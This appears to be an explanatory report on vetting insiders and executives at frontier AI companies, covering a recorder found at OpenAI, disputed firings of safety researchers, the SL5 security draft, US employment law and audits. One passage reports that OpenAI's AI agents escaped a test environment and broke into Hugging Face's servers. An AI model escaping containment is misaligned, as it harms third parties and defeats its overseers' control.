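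In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers also cite the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Over 1,000 people had signed within a week, from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so a shared view of AI policy doesn't explain their agreement. But most of them must have had little direct knowledge of how Anthropic makes its decisions, and signing a statement adds no new observation.

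Anthropic has long answered the charge of inconsistency by arguing that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better to have companies that care about safety at the frontier. A person can sincerely believe this, but the belief is also convenient for a company that earns its money at the frontier, and a less scrupulous competitor could give the same reason. The charge that Anthropic is unsafe concerns the effects of its decisions, so it is weaker evidence about anyone's honesty than its wording might suggest.

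Breaking a promise and revising a policy have different implications for the separate parts of trustworthiness:

| What the company does | Evidence about honesty | Evidence about keeping commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the promise at a real cost | Favourable | Favourable |
| Announces a change before acting against the promise | Favourable, if the stated reasons are the real ones | Depends on whether the promise allowed changes, and whether the new reason was foreseeable |
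| Acts against the promise, then admits it | Mixed | Unfavourable |
| Acts against the promise and conceals it | Unfavourable | Unfavourable |

The February decision belongs in the second row. In Anthropic's favour, the 2023 policy included an amendment procedure that required board approval and consultation with the company's oversight trust, so a careful reader would have known the policy could change.

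One argument against Anthropic is that competition was foreseeable in 2023. A promise to pause is valuable mainly because competitors may not pause, so their carrying on is a weak reason to abandon it. In its original policy, Anthropic considered the possibility of a reckless competitor but envisaged substantially looser limits only in an extreme emergency. Employees may have joined the company, and officials may have trusted it, partly because of the promise, and neither group could refuse the change. On the illustrative interview scale given earlier, an executive who changed a commitment with internal approval and told people promptly would score around 3 or 4 out of 5.

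On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic did not have to do this, so the delay is some evidence that it will accept a disadvantage for the sake of safety. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. The announcement also came less than two weeks after the critical statement, when Anthropic had another reason to show restraint.

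### The recording device at OpenAI

The engineer whom the FBI arrested in October 2026 was an insider. On 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper in the executive conference room. OpenAI determined that someone had installed it about two days earlier. According to the US Department of Justice, security cameras had recorded the engineer near the room on several dates.

Prosecutors also rely on computer records, alleging that the engineer used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and the locations of executives (Kanchwala, 2026, *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*). Someone allegedly used a chatbot account linked to the engineer's spouse to ask about building a continuous recorder. On 5 October, OpenAI's security staff allegedly found a second, similar recorder in the engineer's unattended bag. Prosecutors later alleged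 contact with the Saudi royal family and preparations to leave the country (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*).

The law presumes the engineer innocent. The title of Combs (2026), *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect 'came to the US with a dream'*, quotes the defence lawyer's description of the engineer.

If the allegations are true, physical searches, cameras and logs revealed what a questionnaire or interview at hiring was unlikely to reveal. A Saudi royal had allegedly tried to recruit the engineer for a new AI venture, but that would not have been a reliable warning, because AI engineers receive many job offers and many have contacts abroad. If the contact began after the engineer joined, no check at hiring could have found it. The logged searches for meeting rooms and calendars would not have been a reliable warning either, because many employees look these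 up. The searches became informative once OpenAI had found a recorder in one of those rooms.

Some employees had warned for years that such an attack would be easy. Staff had raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board even before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Five people familiar with the matter said that anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some staff concluded that managers cared more about keeping up with competitors.

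OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working. It said that it keeps the weights and much of its most sensitive work outside the shared code. According to one source, a senior executive had moved a quarter of the production engineers to security work in August 2026, before anyone found the recorder.

Former employees who say they weren't surprised are speaking with hindsight, and every large company has staff who think its security is too weak. Still, the warnings were about a weakness in the company's systems, which managers could have checked without judging anyone's character. OpenAI's high score in the study by Wang and colleagues did not reflect the complaints, because it was based only on what companies chose to publish.

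### Three researchers and a "breach of trust"

On 9 October 2026, the day of the engineer's arrest, OpenAI publicly defended firing three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI did not accuse them of spying, and their dismissal has no known connection to the engineer's case.

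The dispute follows a July incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak said OpenAI told him, without giving details, that he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI systems. According to the researchers' open letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

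Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety above the company's short-term interests. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers also warned in their letter that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged others from speaking freely.

Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule, and OpenAI may have enforced it more strictly because their work was inconvenient. To find out, an investigator would need to know what they shared, whether METR was entitled to it, and how OpenAI treated employees who shared similar information for commercial reasons. OpenAI hasn't published enough for outsiders to answer any of these questions.

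An employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement fails to keep a commitment, but one who withholds relevant facts from an investigator the company invited may be dishonest. Safety researchers are unusually likely to face this conflict because their work involves telling outsiders about the company's problems. If managers use "trust" to mean loyalty, the company can see an employee as untrustworthy for the same conduct that makes the public trust them.

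Accusations of disloyalty can also come from people who are critical of the company's leaders. In October 2023, Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he considered this close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that he discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board. At one point he supported her removal, but in November he and Toner both voted to dismiss Altman.

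Disputed dismissals like these could also distort future tests of whether AI company staff are trustworthy. If a company records dissenters as having breached its trust, a test that predicts those records will partly predict who is willing to dissent. The company might then screen out some of the employees most likely to report an executive's misconduct. Before using such a record, researchers would need someone independent of the company's managers to check what the employee had done.

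## Proposals for vetting AI insiders and executives

Most proposals for vetting people in frontier AI concern insiders. These proposals borrow from the security clearance system, in which checks are deeper for jobs where someone could do more damage. Proposals for vetting executives are rarer and more speculative, partly because it is often unclear who could act on a bad result.

### What AI companies do now

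AI companies are hiring many more people to deal with insider threats. 虎嗅网's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, cites counts of job openings by the recruitment-data firm Revelio Labs. Anthropic had 33 such openings in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and 9 in 2024, and OpenAI had 22, up from 9 in 2025. OpenAI wants its senior investigators to have at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance, whereas in early 2024 it asked investigators for three years. Anthropic's investigators examine security logs and hold sensitive interviews with staff.

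Many of the recruits come from government. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and Anthropic from the US intelligence community. Such people know how to investigate a suspicious log entry, but their experience is weaker evidence that they can judge character, since professionals detect lies barely better than lay people.

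Anthropic told the newspaper that it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. In its filing for a stock market listing, the company reported that people have applied for jobs under false identities, and warned that state-backed actors could pressure employees after they join. Thorough identity checks at hiring should stop many false applicants, but they do not address pressure that begins later.

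OpenAI's job advertisement for a Personnel Security Specialist describes a role managing security clearances for employees who do classified government work. The listed duties don't include deciding who may use an unreleased model or handle the weights, so an engineer with no classified work might never deal with the specialist.

An AI company can't get an engineer a security clearance on its own. According to RAND, a government agency must sponsor the applicant, who must need classified information for official duties. The weights of a commercial model are normally not classified, however dangerous their theft would be. *AI Security Priorities* therefore recommends formal clearance sponsorship for AI companies, and new checks whenever an employee's access changes significantly.

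### Five levels of sensitivity

The most detailed private scheme comes from a task force at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of what a company would need to withstand attacks by the most capable states. The draft is designed for an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but this doesn't commit either company to the standard.

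Under the draft standard, a company assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, from level 1 for ordinary corporate access to level 5 for custodians of the model weights.

| Level | Checks | Monitoring | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A detailed disclosure form | Periodic criminal record checks and account audits | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| 3 | The same form | Heavier | Also to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
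| 4 | The form, plus interviews with the employee and referees | Heavier still | Also to share authority over critical operations and give notice of travel |
| 5 | As at level 4 | Intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Also to follow special rules for custodians and accept restrictions after leaving |

The company repeats the checks every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5. It also repeats them when someone moves to a more sensitive job or when monitoring raises a concern. That is far more often than the old government cycle of five or ten years.

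The disclosure form is a private version of the SF-86, the form US security clearance applicants fill out. It is weaker than the original because lying to the government on the SF-86 is a crime, while lying to an employer usually only risks the job. The company also can't search intelligence files for signs that a foreign spy agency has contacted the applicant. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting inherently limited, and leave open whether any version would be enough without government help. The scheme also has the main weakness of clearances, that nobody knows how well the checks identify people who will later betray trust.

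The levels depend on access to models and critical systems, so a chief executive who never opens the weights could get a low level despite being able to order others to retrain the model. A company that adopted the scheme would need to consider authority as well as access.

### Government help under NSPM-11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies to protect their most advanced technology. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting". A law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), confirms that the arrangement is voluntary.

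The memorandum contains nothing on vetting beyond those four words. It does not specify which employees the agencies would check, what the agencies would tell the company, or whether a rejected employee could appeal. Nevo makes a fuller proposal in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, under which two federal security agencies would design a screening process for AI staff with sensitive access. Nevo expects this to require exceptions to employment law and cites nuclear regulation as a precedent. A company left to arrange its own vetting may underinvest in it, because the company bears only part of the harm from a theft and its competitors may spend less.

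Government help is useful because only the government can check an applicant's name against its intelligence files. But the agencies that would help with vetting are also customers with strong views about how companies should behave. The same memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, one of which is that no company should be able to cut off an AI system the military depends on. A company that relied on these agencies to approve its staff would give them another way to influence it. It could limit this influence by asking only for specific warnings about individuals and making the final decision itself.

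### A graduated scheme for foreign staff

In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Just Security, July 2026), Khawam and Schnabel propose a simpler scheme with three levels of vetting. It starts from US export law, which treats a company's release of controlled technology to a foreign employee inside the United States as an export to the employee's country. Chipmakers and defence contractors have managed such releases for decades with written plans covering who may see what.

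Most employees would only have their immigration status checked and their names compared against government lists of restricted people. Those who use unreleased models, or test whether models can help with weapons or cyberattacks, would also be asked about their ties to certain countries, such as regular travel, business interests and continuing contact with government agents. The few who could move the raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would get the most thorough checks, with a detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and criteria adapted from SEAD 4, the guidelines for US security clearances.

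The scheme reserves its most intrusive checks for very few people, which fits the earlier finding that vetting works best alongside tight limits on access. It also judges people by their contacts and conduct instead of nationality alone. But Khawam and Schnabel designed it mainly to keep controlled technology from reaching other countries, so a US citizen with no foreign ties who wanted to sabotage a model might pass every stage.

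### What employment law allows

US employment law was written mostly for ordinary jobs, and it restricts several of these checks. California's law matters most because most frontier AI companies have their headquarters there. The state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) applies when an employer pays an outside firm to report on someone's character, reputation or way of life. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report.

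These rights help an honest applicant correct mistakes, but they also let a spy learn what the investigators found. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. ICRAA exempts reports that an employer orders because it suspects misconduct, so it restricts routine vetting more than investigations. The law would also affect the confidential reference interviews suggested earlier for executives. An outside interviewer could withhold the witnesses' names, but the candidate might recognise them from what they said.

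Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access. They also suggest that Congress could override the relevant parts of ICRAA for a defined set of AI jobs. Either change would make it easier to catch a spy but harder to correct a mistake, because an engineer who loses access over a secret file can't explain that the file describes someone else with the same name. If Congress changes the law, it should let an independent reviewer with a clearance see the file and hear the engineer's side.

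虎嗅网 quotes the chief security officer of the security company Verkada, who recommends polygraph tests where necessary at companies whose work affects national security. Most AI companies couldn't lawfully do this with ordinary applicants, because the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or requesting a lie-detector test. The act does let an employer ask an employee to take a polygraph test during an investigation of a specific loss, under strict conditions, and it lets the federal government test some contractors' staff. It also covers voice stress analysers and similar devices for judging honesty, so a company that used AI to score a candidate's voice for truthfulness might break the law. Written integrity tests are lawful in most states, though Massachusetts treats them as lie detectors.

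The Americans with Disabilities Act limits when employers can ask medical questions. Before making a job offer, an employer may not ask about disabilities or require a medical examination. After an offer, it may do both if it treats everyone entering the same kind of job alike. For current employees, the questions and examinations must relate to the job and serve a business need. Some psychological tests count as medical examinations. In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled against Rent-A-Center, which had chosen managers using a test designed partly to diagnose mental illness. A questionnaire about honesty is therefore much safer legally than a clinical assessment of psychopathy. A private version of the SF-86 would also need care, because the original includes questions about mental health.

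Federal law also bans discrimination by race, sex, religion and national origin, and some discrimination by citizenship. An employer may reject someone for failing a security requirement that a statute or presidential order imposes on the job, but this exception doesn't cover a company's own vetting scheme. A company also may not use different pass marks for different national groups. If an integrity test gave applicants from one country lower scores because they read the questions differently, the company would have to change the test or stop using it.

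Other limits are easier to work with. OpenAI says in its advertisement that it considers qualified applicants with criminal records, as several California laws require. Under the state's Fair Chance Act, an employer can normally ask about convictions only after making a conditional offer, and must weigh how each one relates to the job. California also won't enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor, so a company could require a former weight custodian to keep its secrets but probably couldn't stop them from joining a rival.

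### Risks to foreign staff and whistleblowers

Vetting for foreign ties will affect a large part of the workforce. Khawam and Schnabel cite an estimate that, as of July 2023, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. If 2,500 of a company's 5,000 staff had close ties to another country, and all five betrayers in the earlier insider case came from this group, 99.8% of the staff with foreign ties would still be harmless.

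A broad rule based on nationality can also cause immediate damage. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide and blocked its own foreign employees from using the models. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June. Researchers who expect such restrictions may take jobs elsewhere, including in China, which actively recruits them. Staff who feel their employer suspects them because of their birthplace may develop the kind of grievance that vetting is supposed to detect.

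Monitoring for insider threats could also flag whistleblowers, as some signs of dissent resemble signs of betrayal. The federal security guidance that the SL5 draft builds on recommends using personnel records to focus monitoring, because conflicts with colleagues and disgruntled behaviour precede some insider crimes. An engineer who argues with managers about an unsafe release, downloads the evidence and contacts an outside expert could look much like a thief.

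Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI employee, warned the board in a memo that the company was doing too little to stop foreign states from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in 2024 for leaking information, and he considers the decision political. 虎嗅网 relays press reports that OpenAI's security team searched the personal phones of the three safety researchers it dismissed in October 2026 and found disappearing messages to an outside researcher. Staff who hear of such cases may decide that raising a concern is too dangerous, even though neither case shows that OpenAI used security rules as a pretext.

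A company could reduce this risk by separating the people who investigate leaks from the managers whom a leak embarrasses. If the subject of an investigation has recently raised a safety concern, someone independent of those managers should have to approve any search. Safety complaints shouldn't count as warning signs in anyone's vetting file.

### Tests of malevolence for people in power

In the boldest proposal for vetting executives, *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) propose developing direct measures of malevolence that are hard to manipulate, and using them to screen heads of government and chief executives. They worry especially about a malevolent person controlling advanced AI.

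Some proponents of vetting worry most about people who have the cruelty, grandiosity and lack of guilt associated with psychopathy but not the impulsiveness. These people avoid prison and have no reason to see a therapist, so they rarely get a diagnosis. They may also present themselves as selfless.

Althaus and Baumann consider several alternatives to questionnaires and interviews, which malevolent people can fake. Former associates could rate the person, but the person might charm or intimidate them. Tests that infer personality from how people perform a task, without revealing the test's purpose, seem to have low validity. Measurements of brain activity might be harder to fake. They might show, for example, whether someone feels pleasure or no distress when seeing another person in pain.

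The best argument offered for a new test for malevolence is that a result everyone trusted would turn private suspicions into common knowledge. Many people suspected that Hitler and Stalin were malevolent, but saying so was dangerous, and without objective evidence others could dismiss the accusation as slander. The same argument applies to a company where several executives privately distrust the chief executive and each is afraid to speak first.

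Supporters have since suggested using such measures to screen job applicants at AI labs, and to assess staff before a promotion or during reviews. A company could start by treating the result as one piece of information, and adopt a fixed cut-off later if the measure proved accurate. Supporters argue that even an imperfect screen would probably be better than none.

The main obstacle is that no such measure exists. Studies have linked brain responses, pupil size and startle reactions to dark traits, but many of the effects are small, and measures that are harder to fake also tend to be noisier. Researchers would need a group of known cases to develop a test. Althaus and Baumann point out that diagnosed psychopaths, the obvious choice, differ from the undetected people the test is meant to find. A test developed on impulsive prisoners might therefore miss a disciplined executive.

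The test would also have to be very accurate. In the earlier executive case, 10% of candidates would abuse their power. The test would have to flag them more than nine times as often as everyone else for a flagged candidate to be more likely than not to abuse power. A test that caught 60% of would-be abusers could wrongly flag no more than about 7% of the rest. Malevolence is also only one reason people abuse power, so even a perfect test for it would miss an executive who meant well but came to believe the rules no longer applied.

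Whoever controls the test could misuse it. Althaus and Baumann themselves warn that governments might falsely label opponents as psychopaths. In an AI company, a rival could demand a test after a policy disagreement, or a chief executive could use one to remove critics. A brain scan is also much harder for outsiders to check than a document. Several laboratories would therefore need to analyse the data without knowing whose it is.

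If people trusted the test, they would also probably be less wary of anyone who passed, which would most benefit someone willing to wait before abusing their power. Employment law would be another obstacle in the United States, because a brain scan that looks for a personality disorder probably counts as a medical examination, and one that looks for lies probably counts as a lie detector.

Research on such measures is still worthwhile because it could use volunteers without affecting anyone's career. A board that used the current versions to choose a chief executive would be basing a serious decision on almost no evidence.

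### Who could act on a bad result

If a company finds something worrying about an engineer, it can suspend their access within minutes. Vetting an executive requires someone who can order the assessment, see the result and enforce a decision. The company's own security team can't do this. A security recruiter quoted by 虎嗅网 said that such teams have no veto and that executives do what they like.

A board has the clearest legal authority, because it appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. But it depends on the executive for much of its information, and OpenAI's directors found in 2023 that staff and investors could get a dismissal reversed. A board would be in a stronger position if it agreed on the consequences of adverse findings before the appointment. The contract could provide for an independent review every two years and list the findings that would lead to a warning, a loss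 of certain powers or dismissal.

A regulator doesn't depend on an executive's goodwill and can demand documents from other companies. Britain's financial regulators used this power against Jes Staley, Barclays' chief executive, after the bank's board had supported him. No American regulator approves AI executives this way. Creating such a regulator would give officials power over people whose companies sell to the government and sometimes refuse its requests. An official could call an executive's refusal to support a military project a character defect. The regulator would need to judge only conduct, such as lying to investigators, and let executives appeal to an independent tribunal.

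A trust could depend less on both the executive and the government. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the main example, and the company set out the trust's powers in the October 2026 filing. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), the trust elects a majority of the board. Its trustees may not directly hold company stock, so they have less to lose personally if dismissing a popular executive lowers the share price.

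A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on matters other than that board majority. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which wouldn't reduce this vote. They lose control only after the number of founders in the holding company has stayed below three for 90 days. Ordinary shareholders therefore couldn't remove an executive whom the founders supported.

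If an assessment went badly for Amodei, the trust's most direct response would be to elect directors willing to act on it, which it could do without outvoting the founders. But replacing directors takes time, and the trust would need its own source of information, because trustees who heard about Amodei only from him would be in no better position than a weak board. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended, so its independence also depends on who can change the rules and how easily. The trust also couldn't stop staff from leaving with a dismissed founder.

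After a worrying but uncertain result, a board could take steps short of dismissal, such as requiring a second signature on decisions about training and release, asking for more frequent audits, or preparing a successor. These steps harm an innocent executive much less than dismissal would, so weaker evidence can justify them. Nuclear reliability programmes apply the same principle when they take someone off sensitive work without blaming them.

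### Each method applied to each group

The table compares the methods for both groups under US law. "Enforceable" means that someone could realistically act on a bad result.

| Method | Group | Valid for this use? | Hard to game? | Lawful? | Enforceable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Insiders | Weakly, for ordinary misconduct | No | Usually, if it isn't a clinical test | Yes |
| Questionnaire | Executives | Almost no evidence | No | Usually, if it isn't a clinical test | Mainly before appointment |
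| Structured interview | Insiders | Yes for performance, little evidence for misconduct | Partly | Yes, with limits on medical questions | Yes |
| Structured interview | Executives | Little evidence, and polish may raise scores | No, unless checked against documents | Yes, with limits on medical questions | Mainly before appointment |
| References | Insiders | Modestly for performance, untested for betrayal | Partly, if the company picks some referees | Yes, but ICRAA may apply | Yes |
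| References | Executives | Promising but untested | Fairly, if the assessor picks the referees | Yes, but ICRAA may apply | If the board is independent |
| Records | Insiders | Yes, but many young staff have none | Fairly | Yes, with limits on criminal and credit records | Yes |
| Records | Executives | Yes for repeated misconduct, but many records are missing | Fairly, though settlements hide some cases | Yes, especially for business conduct | If the board is independent |
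| Continuous vetting | Insiders | Finds problems sooner, effect on betrayal unknown | Partly | With consent, and less freely in some states | Yes |
| Continuous vetting | Executives | Plausible for promises and use of authority, untested | Only if the executive can't edit the records | Yes, for business conduct | If someone independent receives the results |

Records and references are the best starting point for vetting insiders, and a structured interview can fill gaps in the record. Continuous vetting is worth adding for the small group with access to the model weights, because most betrayals begin after hiring. A questionnaire is cheap, but a trained infiltrator could fake the answers.

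For executives, the most useful evidence comes from former subordinates and from documents. A continuing review should examine what executives do at work, such as the changes they make to safety commitments, the objections they overrule and the instructions they give AI agents. No one has tested whether assessments of insiders or executives predict the kind of abuse that matters most, so companies should keep the results and let outside researchers compare them with later misconduct.

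### Arrangements that need less trust

Some safeguards work even if the assessment was wrong. The simplest is a two-person rule like the one for nuclear weapons. In the earlier example of 100 people with access to the weights, a test with a validity of 0.40 reduced the chance that the group included at least one betrayer from 9.5% to 6.4%. Under a two-person rule, a theft would require at least two betrayers, and the chance that the group includes that many is about 0.5% even without the test.

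That figure assumes that the betrayers joined independently and that an honest partner always notices. If an honest partner misses one attempt in ten, the risk rises to about 1.4%, which is still far below what the test achieves. A foreign intelligence service could also recruit the second person after learning who shares the shift, so companies should vary the pairs.

Under the SL5 draft, a company would also physically limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so even a thief with every permission would need a long time to copy a large model. Nevo recommends that no insider be able to copy or alter weights alone. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers drew a similar conclusion about access from the recorder found at OpenAI.

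Controls like these protect files much better than ideas. As RAND notes, the know-how behind AI progress is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise. A researcher can take a training method to another country without copying anything, so vetting is still useful for people who know the most valuable methods. It is also useful for the administrators who run the controls.

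Shared authority is harder to apply to executives, because the second person usually reports to the first, and a subordinate who fears dismissal provides little independent check. Changing a model's aims or removing a major safeguard should require a second signature from someone the executive can't dismiss, such as a director chosen by a trust. This requirement would slow urgent decisions, so the company should apply it to only a few kinds of decision.

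Audits can check what executives tell their boards and the public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts verify companies' safety and security claims using confidential information, including governance records and interviews with staff. It defines four levels of assurance, ranging from the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them, to the highest, where they could rule out significant deception by the company. The two highest levels aren't yet feasible, and the paper recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

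An audit of that kind could establish whether a safety test took place and whether the board saw the result, without anyone having to judge the chief executive's character. It would be less likely to catch an executive who had falsified the records. The full report would normally go to the board and the executives, but if it contains evidence against an executive, the independent directors should receive it first. Auditors also need protection from the company they examine, such as rules that stop the company from shopping for a favourable auditor and waiting periods before auditors can take a job there.

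Audits and assessments both depend on staff who are willing to speak. METR includes non-retaliation protections in a sample safety framework for AI companies. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, required the largest developers to give staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and to keep reports about an executive from reaching that executive. It protected employees in safety roles who reported to managers, the state attorney general or federal authorities. It didn't list outside evaluators such as METR, so employees who took a concern to one had less protection. Companies could close this gap in their contracts with evaluators by specifying what staff may disclose and promising not to punish them for disclosing it.
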